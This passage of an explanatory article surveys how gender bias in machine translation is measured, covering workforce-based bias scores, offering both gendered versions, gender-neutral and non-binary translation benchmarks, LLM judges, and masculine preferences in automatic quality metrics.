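| American labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
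| Hungarian opinion survey | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

Scoring the same translations against data on American instead of Hungarian workers raised the error rate by nine points. Some of the rise may come from differences in which jobs were included, because the American statistics covered only 239 occupational categories and the Hungarian census covered 485.

Always choosing the majority gender is a strange ideal. If women made up 45% of every occupation, the optimal translator would never write "she". The score for a wrong pronoun also rises very quickly as a job becomes dominated by one gender. It is 1.7 for statisticians, 73% of whom are women in Hungary, but 98 for a job in which 99% of workers are of one gender. The highest score in the study was 173, while the median among the biased translations was about 1. The building industry had the highest average bias, which was against men, but a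 few uses of "she" in jobs that hardly any women do could produce that result.

Reliability is also a problem, because a figure based on one sentence pattern may not hold for another. Farkas and Németh noticed that starting the Hungarian sentence with a capital letter, or dropping the word for "a", could change the pronoun in the translation. Adding "very bad" before the job title cut the share of "she" from 21% to 9%.

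### Real jobs and imagined ones

For the opinion survey, 1,000 Hungarians rated jobs on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine, with 200 people rating each job. Google Translate's pronouns disagreed with the ratings for 20 of the 100 jobs and with the census for 30. Only 20% of respondents said they had based their ratings on the actual numbers of men and women. The others mostly thought of the personality or physical abilities a job calls for.

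Farkas and Németh count closeness to the survey as lower bias. But a system that matched the survey perfectly would reproduce Hungarian stereotypes, which is one of the faults researchers want to detect, so the survey is more useful for explaining the system's choices than for judging them.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues looked for the same pattern with a much larger set of texts. Their GAMBIT-MT dataset has 9,805 short English texts covering all 436 occupations in an international classification. They first searched more than 250,000 real texts but found usable examples for only 43 occupations, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the texts, including news reports, stories and conversations. Experts then removed any that were unnatural or revealed a gender.

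Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek, and Claude then identified the gender of each job title. It was right at least 98% of the time on a set of check texts, but it had written those texts itself, and machine translations may be harder to read. Claude was also one of the six systems being tested.

The researchers grouped some of the jobs by how masculine or feminine people had rated them in a 1975 study. In French, Google Translate used the masculine about 98% of the time for jobs rated masculine or neutral, and about 55% of the time for jobs rated feminine.

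For each system and language, the share of feminine translations correlated at least as well with the 1975 ratings as with current labour statistics. The differences were small (0 to 0.13) and came from only 59 groups of jobs, so they are not strong evidence on their own. But one would expect 50-year-old ratings to fit the translations worse than current figures do, and Farkas and Németh found the same tendency with a recent survey.

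### Totals and single jobs

The table gives masculine GRAPE scores for four of the six systems over the whole dataset. NLLB-1.3B and M2M100 are freely available translation models.

| System | French, even split | French, workforce | Greek, even split | Greek, workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Google Translate | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
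| NLLB-1.3B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

A score of 0.92 against an even split means that 96% of the gendered translations were masculine. Judging from the scores, the French workforce reference is about 51% male, so using it instead of an even split hardly changes the result. The Greek workforce reference is about 57% male, so the masculine excess looks smaller against it than against an even split.

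For a single job, the choice of reference can change the score greatly. More than 90% of France's administrative and specialised secretaries were women in 2023, but most systems translated them as masculine over 80% of the time. Those systems get a masculine score of at least 0.6 when the reference is an even split, and at least 7 when it is the actual workforce.

Errors can also cancel out in a total, so a system that translated every nurse as a man and every plumber as a woman could score close to 0 overall. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues therefore also examined each occupation separately. On average, the systems gave one gender to more than 80% of the translations in 374 of the 436 occupations, and always gave the same gender in 293 of them. The split was between 30:70 and 70:30 in only about 30 occupations. Changing the type of text or the context rarely changed the gender.

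Murillo and colleagues used GRAPE for individual jobs in their Basque study. They built a test, WinoMTeus, by translating the WinoMT sentences into Basque, correcting them by hand and removing duplicates, which left 1,827 sentences. The Basque sentences lose the "he" or "she" of the original. They compared the Spanish and French output with figures from the Basque public employment service for July 2025.

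In Spanish, housekeepers had a masculine score of 23.4 and tailors had 12.4, which makes the error for housekeepers look almost twice as bad. Working backwards from the formula, however, the systems used the masculine for about 85% of housekeepers and 98% of tailors. The score for housekeepers is higher only because 3.5% of real housekeepers are men, compared with 7.3% of tailors, and the formula divides by that share. (The score for cashiers, 6.9, is slightly above the 6.6 that the formula allows for a job in which 13.2% of workers are men, so at least one of the published figures must be off.)

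Murillo and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each job's share of feminine translations and its real share of women. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in Spanish, at 0.49, compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for a small Llama model. The correlation measures whether a system distinguishes between jobs, while GRAPE measures how far its output is from the reference. A system with a strong masculine default can therefore still have a high correlation. If its share of feminine translations were a tenth of the real share of women in every job, such as 9% for a job that is 90% female and 5% for one that is 50% female, its correlation would be 1.

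Some bias scores result from mistranslation. One model appeared to favour women strongly when translating *ertzain* (a Basque police officer) because it often wrote *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force, which is a feminine noun.

### When the target language has no gender to choose

A system translating into Basque rarely has to choose a gender, so counting masculine forms reveals little. Murillo and colleagues instead tested whether translations into Basque are equally good for sentences about men and women. Their FLORES+Gender test has 363 Spanish sentences and 155 English ones, mostly from news, travel and children's texts, each in a masculine and a feminine version. The gender is specified in the source, and bias is measured as a departure from equal translation quality between the two versions.

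They found little difference. The 15 systems, two source languages and two quality measures gave 60 comparisons, of which five were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three. Two of the five favoured the feminine versions.

Three systems did have a clearer advantage for masculine versions of Spanish sentences that use a generic masculine, such as *los parisinos* (Parisians). But *las parisinas* refers only to women, so the two versions differ in meaning as well as grammar, and the result does not isolate the effect of gender.

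### Should translations match the workforce?

Farkas and Németh reject the even split as a standard because most occupations are not evenly split between men and women, and they think a translator that reproduces this imbalance is only reflecting the social world. They count a translator as biased if it amplifies existing segregation. There is also a practical argument for their position. Someone translating a text about a real midwife will usually want the feminine, and an even split would translate half of all midwives as men.

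The accuracy argument does not quite support matching the workforce's gender ratio, though. Suppose again that 85% of engineers are men, and that a system has to guess each engineer's gender with no clues.

| Rule | All engineers with the right gender | Men with the right gender | Women with the right gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Masculine at random 85% of the time | 74.5% | 85% | 15% |
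| Masculine at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always choosing the masculine gives the most correct guesses, but it gets every woman's gender wrong. An even split divides the errors equally between men and women but produces more of them. Matching the workforce's gender ratio is a compromise between the two, and accuracy alone does not justify it.

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, describe the wider problem as a conflict between reflecting the world as it is (descriptive accuracy) and as it ought to be (normative correctness). Removing bias from a language model can also remove useful information about how people speak, but leaving the bias in can spread it. They compare a corrected model to an imaginary camera that blurs out anything immoral and so cannot help identify a robber.

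Deery and Bailey also quote the philosopher Rima Basu on cases where statistics support a belief that may be wrong to hold. Where past discrimination has made skin colour a good guide to who is on the staff, it may still be unfair to assume from someone's skin colour that they work there. A woman engineer could make the same complaint about being translated as the masculine *el ingeniero*, even if the guess is usually right. Deery and Bailey add that a biased model reaches far more people than the writers it learned from did. Some of those people then repeat the bias in texts that train the next models.

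Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues borrow this distinction, using labour statistics as the standard of accuracy and an even gender split as the ideal. But Deery and Bailey mean accuracy about how people use words. If most writers call engineers "he", a system could reflect that usage accurately while misrepresenting how many engineers are women.

The camera comparison is also weaker when the source leaves gender open. A camera that blurs a robber's face removes information that was in front of the lens, whereas a translator who renders the Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* ("he/she is a doctor") as "he is a doctor" adds information that wasn't in the source, even if statistics support the guess.

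Men's share of the workforce is most useful as an upper limit, which is what Prates and colleagues had in mind. A system that translates jobs as masculine far more often than men hold them can't be defended as realistic, and most of the systems in these studies fail even this lenient test. Below the limit, whether a system counts as biased depends on how one weighs correct guesses against equal treatment. It also depends on which workforce is relevant, since French is spoken well beyond France and a novel set in 1950 has little to do with current employment.

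### When a system shows both versions

A system can avoid guessing by offering both genders. In December 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that Google would do this for some single English words and for sentences translated from Turkish into English. For *o bir doktor*, Google Translate then gave both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the three steps. A classifier decided whether the Turkish left gender open, which was true of about 10% of requests. The translation model then produced a feminine and a masculine version. A final check rejected the pair if the versions differed in anything except gender, for example if one had "really" and the other "actually". Because the check was strict, the system showed both versions for only about 60% of the eligible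 sentences. A later method translated the sentence once and then rewrote the translation in the other gender, which kept the rest of the wording the same.

Along with the new method, Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, introduced a different definition of bias, under which a translation is biased if it chooses a gender that the source does not specify. This is the fourth standard from the engineer example, so a system that splits its guesses evenly is as biased as one that always writes "he". Google reported how much each new system reduced the share of biased translations compared with its ordinary system. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% to 95%.

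If the ordinary system always guessed a gender, a 95% reduction in bias means that the new system shows both versions for 95% of the ambiguous sentences. This figure is recall, so a system could get a perfect score by showing both versions of every sentence, including "My mother is a doctor". A test therefore also needs to measure precision, the share of sentences shown in both versions that are actually ambiguous, which Google reported as 97%.

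Garg, Gheini and colleagues at Apple built a test that combines sentences that leave gender open with sentences that settle it (*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, 2024). Their best model for Spanish had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 92.0%. For Russian, the figures were 80.7% and 77.2%.

Sentences about several people need further checks. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish versions, because each person can be a man or a woman, and a sentence with three people of unspecified gender would have eight. Garg and colleagues' model produces one sentence with a choice at each gendered word and links each choice to a person. Their test checks these links, because choosing *la secretaria* must also change "angry" to *enojada*.

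They also use BLEU to compare the quality of the all-masculine and all-feminine versions. An ordinary single-output system's scores against the all-masculine and all-feminine Spanish references differed by 10.4 points, mostly because the system favoured masculine forms. The new model reduced the difference to 1.0 point without changing general translation quality in Spanish.

Reference distributions are still useful when a system offers double translations. By the time of Farkas and Németh's study, Google showed both versions for single Hungarian sentences, but still chose one pronoun for each sentence in a longer text or a whole document. Deery and Bailey give a Turkish example that means "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." Google's English version ended with "She is a nurse". Offering both pronouns would also have been wrong, because the first sentence identifies the nurse as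 John's brother.

A test of a system with this feature has to count the double translations and the remaining guesses separately. Suppose the system in the engineer example starts showing both versions for 60 of its 100 sentences and uses the masculine for the other 40. It now makes 40 masculine guesses instead of 90, but its masculine GRAPE score against an even split rises from 0.8 to 1 because the score covers only the remaining guesses.

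## How is a translation scored when it should be gender-neutral or non-binary?

A system that shows only a masculine and a feminine version leaves out non-binary people, and running text usually needs a single version. If that version must be gender-neutral, a tester has to recognise neutral wording, which can take many forms.

### What a language can offer

Rewording uses only established words. A writer can replace "the teachers" with "the teaching staff", or "pensioners" with "people who receive a pension". *Building Bridges* (2024) introduces a dictionary and test data for German. It gives the example of "the students", which a system may translate as the masculine *die Studenten*. A German writer can avoid the masculine form by using *die Studierenden* ("those studying").

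Other writers change the endings of words. In French, *enseignant·e* uses a dot to combine the masculine and feminine words for a teacher. Writing out both words, as in *enseignants et enseignantes*, makes women visible but does not explicitly include non-binary people.

Neopronouns are newly created pronouns, such as "xe" in English. The French *iel* combines *il* (he) and *elle* (she), and writers use it much like the English singular "they".

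### Why checks of word forms fail

The WinoMT method finds the word for the person in the translation and reads its grammatical gender. Manna and colleagues still used a check of this kind in November 2026. The method works for *el doctor* and *la doctora* because the noun's gender matches the person's. In neutral wording, the two are often unrelated, as in these Italian and German examples from *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025).

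| English | Neutral wording | Literal meaning | Grammatical gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| pensioners | Italian *le persone pensionate* | pensioned people | feminine |
| pensioners | Italian *chi percepisce una pensione* | those who receive a pension | no noun for the person |
| the Commissioner | Italian *il membro della Commissione* | the member of the Commission | masculine |
| pensioners | German *die Menschen in Rente* | people in retirement | masculine |
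| the Commissioner | German *das Kommissionsmitglied* | the Commission member | neuter |

A word-form check would record women in the first row and men in the third and fourth. In the second row, it might link "pensioners" to *pensione*, the pension itself, and record a feminine form. It would record only the last row as neutral, and only because the German word for "member" is grammatically neuter. Italian has no neuter, so the check could never classify an Italian noun as neutral.

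Software trained on ordinary French has no category for words with new gender-inclusive endings, such as *diététicien·ne* (dietitian), so it may label them masculine or fail to analyse them. To score neutral translations, a judge has to consider what each phrase conveys about a person's gender.

### mGeNTE

Savoldi and colleagues built mGeNTE, the largest test of this kind, from European Parliament debates. It extends GeNTE, an English–Italian test introduced in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), to Spanish, German and Greek. Each language has 1,500 sentences in two equal sets.

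Set-N contains English sentences that leave gender open, such as "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", and their translations should be neutral. Set-G contains sentences that state the gender, such as "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", and their translations should be gendered. A system that neutralises everything fails half the test. Few of the original Set-G sentences referred to women, so the researchers changed the gender in many of them to balance the set. They also edited some sentences about several people so that each needs only one kind of form, which makes the test easier to score but less like real text.

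They tested five open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. The prompt explained when to use gendered and neutral language and gave four worked examples. Some versions added detailed guidelines or told the model that it specialised in gender-neutral language. The model had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it.

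The labels were mostly right, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94, and the models consistently used the correct gendered forms in Set-G. They did much worse at writing neutral translations. In many cases, a model produced a neutral translation for fewer than half of the sentences it had labelled neutral. Qwen was the best overall. It did clearly better than this in Spanish and German, and so did Phi in German. Neutral translations were rarest in Greek and Italian. The models were weaker at Greek in general, but their Italian was otherwise about as good as their Spanish.

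The guidelines and the specialist role improved the results, especially for the larger models. Without either, Llama 3.3 70B fell to the level of the small models. The scores therefore measure a model combined with a prompt, not what a translation app does when nobody asks for neutral language.

The high label scores are also less impressive than they look, because Set-N contains no gender cues by design, and a program that only searched for words like "he" and "Mrs" would do well. An analysis of Qwen suggested that it defaulted to neutral whenever such words were missing. That shortcut would fail if the previous paragraph had identified the pensioners as women.

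### When a language model is the judge

Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the translations. It had to list every phrase that referred to people, mark each as masculine, feminine or neutral, check it against the English, and then judge the whole sentence. Piergentili (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, had found that all five models he tested judged more accurately when they labelled phrases first. A translation counts as gendered if even one reference to people is gendered.

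To check the judges, native speakers labelled 1,000 of the translations as gendered or neutral. The table shows how often each judge agreed with those labels.

| Judge | Spanish | Italian | Greek | German | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90% | 87% | 88% | 84% | 85% |

(With 250 translations per language, Qwen's four scores would average 87%, so at least one of the published figures must be off.)

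Half of these translations came from Set-G, where nearly all the output was gendered. If half of the Set-N translations were gendered too, a judge that always answered "gendered" would be right about 75% of the time. Qwen's 85% is a fairly modest improvement.

Judging errors usually make systems look more alike, just as wrong gender labels shrink a measured gap between men and women. If the judge misclassifies 8% of neutral translations and 8% of gendered ones, a 20-point gap between two systems shrinks to about 17 points. If both error rates are 15%, the gap shrinks to 14 points, but in both cases the better system still scores higher.

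Judge errors that differ between systems are a bigger problem. Suppose two systems each neutralise half of the sentences, but one often uses unusual neutral wording that the judge labels as gendered, while the other makes subtle gendered slips that the judge labels as neutral. If the judge is wrong about 8% of each system's translations, always in these directions, it will score the first system at 42% neutral and the second at 58%. At an error rate of 15%, the scores will be 35% and 65%, a gap of 30 points between two equally good systems. These are worst cases, but the judge's overall accuracy figure cannot rule them out. If a ranking depends on a gap of a few points, people need to check the judge's labels for each system separately.

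A judge may also be less reliable when it has to give a grade instead of a yes or no. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, asked a newer Qwen model to rate the inclusivity of 114 Polish translations from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at only 0.52 with a human evaluator's and were lower on average.

Savoldi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o is a commercial product that its owner can change or withdraw. Next year's scores might then differ from this year's because the model doing the scoring has changed.

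### Counting new forms in French

In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) tested whether systems use new French forms such as *iel* and *un·e*. They wrote 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, with help from OpenAI models, and made a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version of each. This gave 2,418 English–French pairs, 806 of them inclusive.

Four open models from 2023 and 2024 translated the English with four prompts. The "moral" prompt told the model that it was unbiased and LGBTQA+ friendly, and the "linguistic" prompt listed some of the new French forms. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences had at least one such form in their translations.

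| Prompt | Llama3.3-70B | Gemma2-2B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Moral | 19 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Linguistic | 12 | 29 | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 86 | 49 | 42 | 2 |

The best result is below 11%, but the test makes a high score difficult. Five of the 13 sentences for each occupation are ambiguous in English, so "An engineer works at an industrial site" appears three times, with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French translation as the correct answer. A system given only the English cannot tell which one is expected. These ambiguous sentences make up 310 of the 806 inclusive ones. If all 86 successes in the best result were among the other 496, the success rate on those would be 17%.

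The linguistic prompt also told the models to use the new forms only if "explicitly requested". Jourdan and colleagues added a reminder to use ordinary masculine or feminine forms otherwise, because the models had started making every sentence neutral. At least some of the models could therefore produce the new forms, and the counts are low partly because it was unclear when to use them. The count also leaves out sentences made neutral by rewording.

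A separate analysis of 246 sentences with the singular "they" gives clearer evidence of failure, because translating one person as several is a mistake whatever one thinks of *iel*. Gemma2-2B mostly translated "they" as a French plural, usually *ils*, and still did so in nearly half of cases with the more helpful prompts. Some of the English sentences could be read as plural, but Jourdan and colleagues say most could not.

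### Neopronouns in earlier commercial systems

In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate 164 English sentences with eight sets of pronouns into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not cover Farsi). Native speakers checked the translations by hand.

The systems translated about 90% of ordinary pronouns, including "they", but copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in roughly 58% of cases. When they did translate "xe" and "ey", they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. Some translations made no sense, such as a German version of "Olivia found eir ring" that treated "Eir" as a type of ring (*Eir-Ring*). Even sentences with "they" were sometimes ungrammatical in translation, including half of those translated into Italian.

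Copying a pronoun is hard to score because it may be what the person wants, so Lauscher and colleagues reported it separately instead of counting it as an error. Translation from Danish into English was easier to judge because English has "they" as an equivalent for the gender-neutral Danish pronoun *hen*. The systems never used "they", and translated *hen* as "he" about 72% of the time. *Translate With Care* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4, Google Translate and four other systems had accuracies near zero on neutral pronouns in languages such as Turkish and Persian.

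Part of the difficulty came from the English pronouns themselves. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes an older English-only test in which language models were given a person's pronouns and then had to fill a gap in a sentence. The models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns.

### Masculine generics without translation

Language models also default to the masculine when they write French from scratch. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, 10,000 everyday French requests that mentioned no particular person and contained no masculine generics (masculine nouns used for people in general). On average, 27.57% of the answers contained a masculine generic. For 4,556 requests that did contain masculine generics, the average was 78.55%.

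The lower figure is misleading because many answers do not mention people. Among answers that do, the rate was between 69% and 76%. Human writers were no better on this measure. Neutral nouns such as *personne* made up 15% to 18% of the models' nouns for people in the first experiment, and inclusive forms made up less than 1%. The models used neopronouns only when explaining what neopronouns were.

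These results suggest that a system follows ordinary French usage when it translates "the students" as *les étudiants*, but they do not show whether a test should accept that usage.

### Which answer is correct?

The main tests define a good translation differently. Piergentili's doctoral thesis distinguishes conservative approaches, which use standard words to avoid gender, from innovative ones, which represent non-binary people explicitly. mGeNTE follows the conservative approach, FairTranslate counts innovative forms, and Wróblewska and Żuk's Polish dataset mostly uses forms that name both men and women.

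| Form | mGeNTE instructions | FairTranslate count | Polish dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | wanted | not counted | accepted |
| Masculine and feminine written out | to be avoided | not counted | accepted, and the most common solution |
| New non-binary forms | to be avoided | wanted | left out as not yet standard |

A system could therefore follow one test's instructions perfectly and score zero on another.

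Institutions also disagree about gender-neutral language. The European Parliament has published guidelines for it, and the dictionary *Le Robert* has included the pronoun *iel*. The Académie française, the official authority on French, holds the traditional view that the masculine is already neutral. Even people who favour new forms differ on how to write them, using *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e* or *enseignantE*, so Jourdan and colleagues supply a program that converts between variants.

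When three professional translators neutralised the same 200 mGeNTE sentences, their solutions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) reports only moderate agreement on whether neutral Italian translations were acceptable, and predicts that these judgements will change as people get used to neutral forms.

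The people most affected also disagree about how to translate pronouns. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed just under 50 people, mostly recruited through LGBTQIA+ groups. The most popular choice was to use a matching pronoun in the other language, but many preferred to avoid pronouns. When asked to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" into German, participants repeated Liam's name, restructured the sentence, wrote *die Person* or used the neopronoun *dey*.

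The best argument for neutral forms is that they don't add gender to a source that leaves it open, whereas readers tend to take even a generic masculine as male. Doyen and Todirascu describe a 2017 French survey in which people asked to name a celebrity named women more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording.

Critics object that new forms break the rules of the language and that symbols and long paraphrases are harder to read. The first objection applies mainly to new endings and pronouns, since a paraphrase such as *le persone pensionate* ("retired people") is ordinary Italian. The extra length may matter less than it seems. A 2024 study by Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found that inclusive language would affect under 1% of words in German press texts.

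Loss of meaning is a more serious problem, and it appears even in mGeNTE's professional translations. The English pensioners sentence is about pensioners in general, but one Spanish version begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, which means that some pensioners are in favour. The sentence is in Set-N, where neutral translations are correct, so a judge that checks only gender would give this version full marks. Two German translators neutralised "we women" as "we", which removes the point of the sentence, but that sentence is in Set-G, where a system should not neutralise at all.

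Neutral wording can also hide people who want to be visible. Savoldi and colleagues present neutral wording as one option alongside explicitly non-binary language, and Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose where possible. A tester who knows which form the user asked for can at least check whether the system used it.

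## Do automatic quality metrics favour one gender?

Most automatic metrics give a translation one score for overall quality, and their designers did not have gender in mind. If such a metric scores *la doctora* slightly lower than *el doctor*, that difference can affect every system trained, tuned or ranked with it.

### How software grades a translation

BLEU does not inherently favour one gender, but it measures overlap with a human reference, so a translation scores higher when it uses the gender the human translator chose. If the reference for "The doctor arrived late" is *El doctor llegó tarde*, then *La doctora llegó tarde* matches only two words out of four, although the English could refer to a man or a woman.

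COMET is a neural network trained on people's ratings of earlier translations. Given the source, the translation and a reference, it predicts the rating a person would give. It can score a good paraphrase highly, but it still depends heavily on the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, replaced one input at a time with an unrelated sentence. For German into English, the average COMET score of a good translation fell from 0.89 to 0.85 when the source was replaced, and to 0.43 when the reference was replaced. They point out that a single reference records one translator's choice of gender, which should not be treated as a fact about the source.

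Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against the source text, without a reference translation. Examples include CometKiwi, which is related to COMET, and a version of Google's MetricX. Researchers can also ask an LLM for a score from 0 to 100. Without a reference, the score can't depend on which gender a human translator chose, so any preference for one gender must come from the metric itself.

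Learned metrics can favour either gender. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for metrics, includes German, French and Italian sentences that specify someone's gender, such as one about *die Bäckerin*, paired with an English reference that says only "the baker". The metric has to score "the female baker" above "the male baker". COMET-22 got this right for about 97% of women in typically male jobs but only 19% of men in typically female jobs. One version of MetricX showed nearly the reverse pattern, with 3% and 62% for the same groups. CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference and so wasn't affected by its ambiguity, was right about 90% of the time or more in every group.

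### What a small penalty can do

Developers use these scores to discard poor sentence pairs from training data, choose among candidate translations and compare systems. In their 2026 competition entry, Wu and colleagues had LLMs compare the candidates two at a time and kept the one with the most votes. The organisers of the 2025 competition first ranked the entries with automatic metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warn that this may favour systems that used QE to pick their output.

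Suppose a system produces four candidate translations of a sentence about a doctor of unknown gender, and the metric is accurate except that it subtracts 0.02 from the score of every feminine version.

| Candidate | Gender | Real quality | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | masculine | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B | feminine | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| C | masculine | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | feminine | 0.81 | 0.79 |

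B is the best translation, but the metric picks A. Suppose the system chooses translations this way for 100 sentences, and the best candidate is feminine in 50 of them. If its lead over the best masculine candidate is under 0.02 in 20 of those 50, a penalty of just over 2% makes the metric pick 70 masculine translations and 30 feminine ones, instead of 50 of each.

The penalty matters most when the candidates are close in quality and include both genders. If all four candidates were masculine, even a fair metric would pick a masculine one.

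### Scoring both versions of one translation

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 QE metrics for such a penalty. Seven were neural networks from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families, and four were LLMs, including GPT-4o. Each metric scored two human translations of the same English sentence, one masculine and one feminine, that differed only in the gendered words. Most of the sentences came from the Wikipedia test by Currey and colleagues, which covers eight target languages.

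When the English did not specify gender, the feminine version scored significantly lower than the masculine one for most metrics and languages. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in six languages and published the sizes of the gaps. The 2022 version of CometKiwi scored feminine translations at between 97.8% (French) and 99.4% (German) of the masculine score. A larger version from 2023, CometKiwi 23 XL, scored them at 90.3% in French.

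When the sentence itself specified the gender, Zaranis and colleagues counted an error if the correct version did not score higher than the incorrect one. The best metric, CometKiwi 23 XXL, erred in 7% of cases and was the only one to do slightly better with women. Averaged over the languages, the other ten made between 1.13 and 1.81 times as many errors for women as for men.

The gap was often much wider when only the preceding sentence revealed the gender. These metrics normally score single sentences, so the researchers supplied the context by putting the preceding English sentence in front of both the source and the translation.

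| Metric | Errors when the person is a man | Errors when the person is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 9% | 19% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 17% | 26% |
| xCOMET XXL | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 61% |

Three of the smaller neural metrics made more errors about men in this test. That changed when the researchers also translated the earlier sentence. The 2022 CometKiwi then made errors for 10% of men and 28% of women. Some of this gap could come from gender errors in the machine translation of the earlier sentence.

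Most of GPT-4o's errors were ties. Its overall error rate was 44%, but it gave both versions the same score in 38% of cases and scored the wrong version higher in only about 6%. Mistral 7B, the smallest LLM, had a nearly even feminine-to-masculine ratio (0.996) on sentences that left gender open. This is weak evidence that it is unbiased, because it often failed to tell the two versions apart, giving 85% of pairs the same score in the test with an earlier sentence.

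Zaranis and colleagues also looked at what happens when developers use these scores to filter training data. At a typical cut-off of 0.8, filtering with CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations and 63% of the feminine ones. A collection that started with equal numbers would end up 46% feminine.

Using a metric to choose among candidate translations had a smaller effect. TowerInstruct, a translation LLM, wrote 50 candidates for each sentence that left gender open, and CometKiwi picked one. On a scale where 0 means equal numbers of masculine and feminine translations and negative scores mean more masculine ones, the system's ordinary output scored −45.7. The score was −46.8 after selection with the 2022 CometKiwi and −43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Most of the imbalance was therefore present before any metric was applied. The XXL version reduced it, even though Zaranis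 and colleagues had found a stronger masculine preference in that version than in the 2022 one. A metric's gap on matched pairs evidently doesn't predict its effect on real candidates, which differ in much more than gender.

### Plumbers and midwives

A larger test followed at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers can submit difficult examples for other teams' metrics to score. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) started from the English texts about occupations that the same researchers had used for their GRAPE scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text into 11 languages with grammatical gender, including Arabic, Greek and Icelandic, and then rewrote each translation in the other gender. It also translated the English texts into Turkish and Finnish, which served as two more source languages. The researchers removed texts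 whose two versions were identical in any language, leaving 8,771 of the 9,805 for each of the 33 language pairs.

A newer Claude model checked a tenth of the pairs and found that gender was the only difference in 98% of the Portuguese pairs but 87% of the Icelandic ones. Many of the pairs it flagged were fine, but the Icelandic pairs do have a problem. In the published example, the two versions add "Mr" and "Mrs" before "professor", which are not in the English.

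All ten metrics in the analysis gave significantly different scores to the two versions. Filandrianos and colleagues express the average difference as a percentage of the range between each metric's lowest and highest scores, from 3.1% for Polyic-3 to 104% for UvA-MT. The 104% is impossible under this definition, because an average difference cannot exceed the range. The researchers may have calculated the range from averages, which vary less than single scores. That would inflate all the percentages, so they are a poor guide to which metric is worst. For the 2022 CometKiwi, the raw difference averaged 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

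The differences were also larger with English sources than with Finnish or Turkish ones. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest this is because English carries stronger associations between gender and jobs. A simpler explanation is that UvA-MT, which had by far the largest differences, scored only translations from English, so it raised only the English average.

The results by occupation are more informative because they show which gender the metrics favoured. Metrics favoured the masculine most for jobs such as ships' engineers, plumbers and people who set off explosives. They favoured the feminine for jobs such as fashion models, childcare workers and midwives. Averaged over all the metrics, the masculine lead was between 15% and 18% of the range in the ten most masculine jobs, while the feminine lead was never above 7.2% in the ten most feminine jobs. One metric, Polycand-2, scored the masculine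 higher even in nine of those ten.

The gap also tended to grow with the share of gendered words in a text. A metric may therefore penalise the same choice of gender several times, once for each article and adjective that agrees with it.

### A fault in the metric or a real difference?

If the source says "she" and the masculine version scores higher, the metric has made a mistake, however natural the masculine sounds.

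The case is less clear when the source does not specify gender. The masculine and feminine translations are then equally faithful, but a quality score also covers fluency, meaning how natural and grammatical the text is. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) treats fluency as a property of the translation alone. If native speakers find a newly coined feminine job title awkward, a metric that scores it lower correctly predicts their ratings. But a feminine form can be rare without being awkward. *Fontanera* is regular Spanish for a woman plumber, and a metric that scores it lower because few texts mention women plumbers is penalising rarity rather than poor quality.

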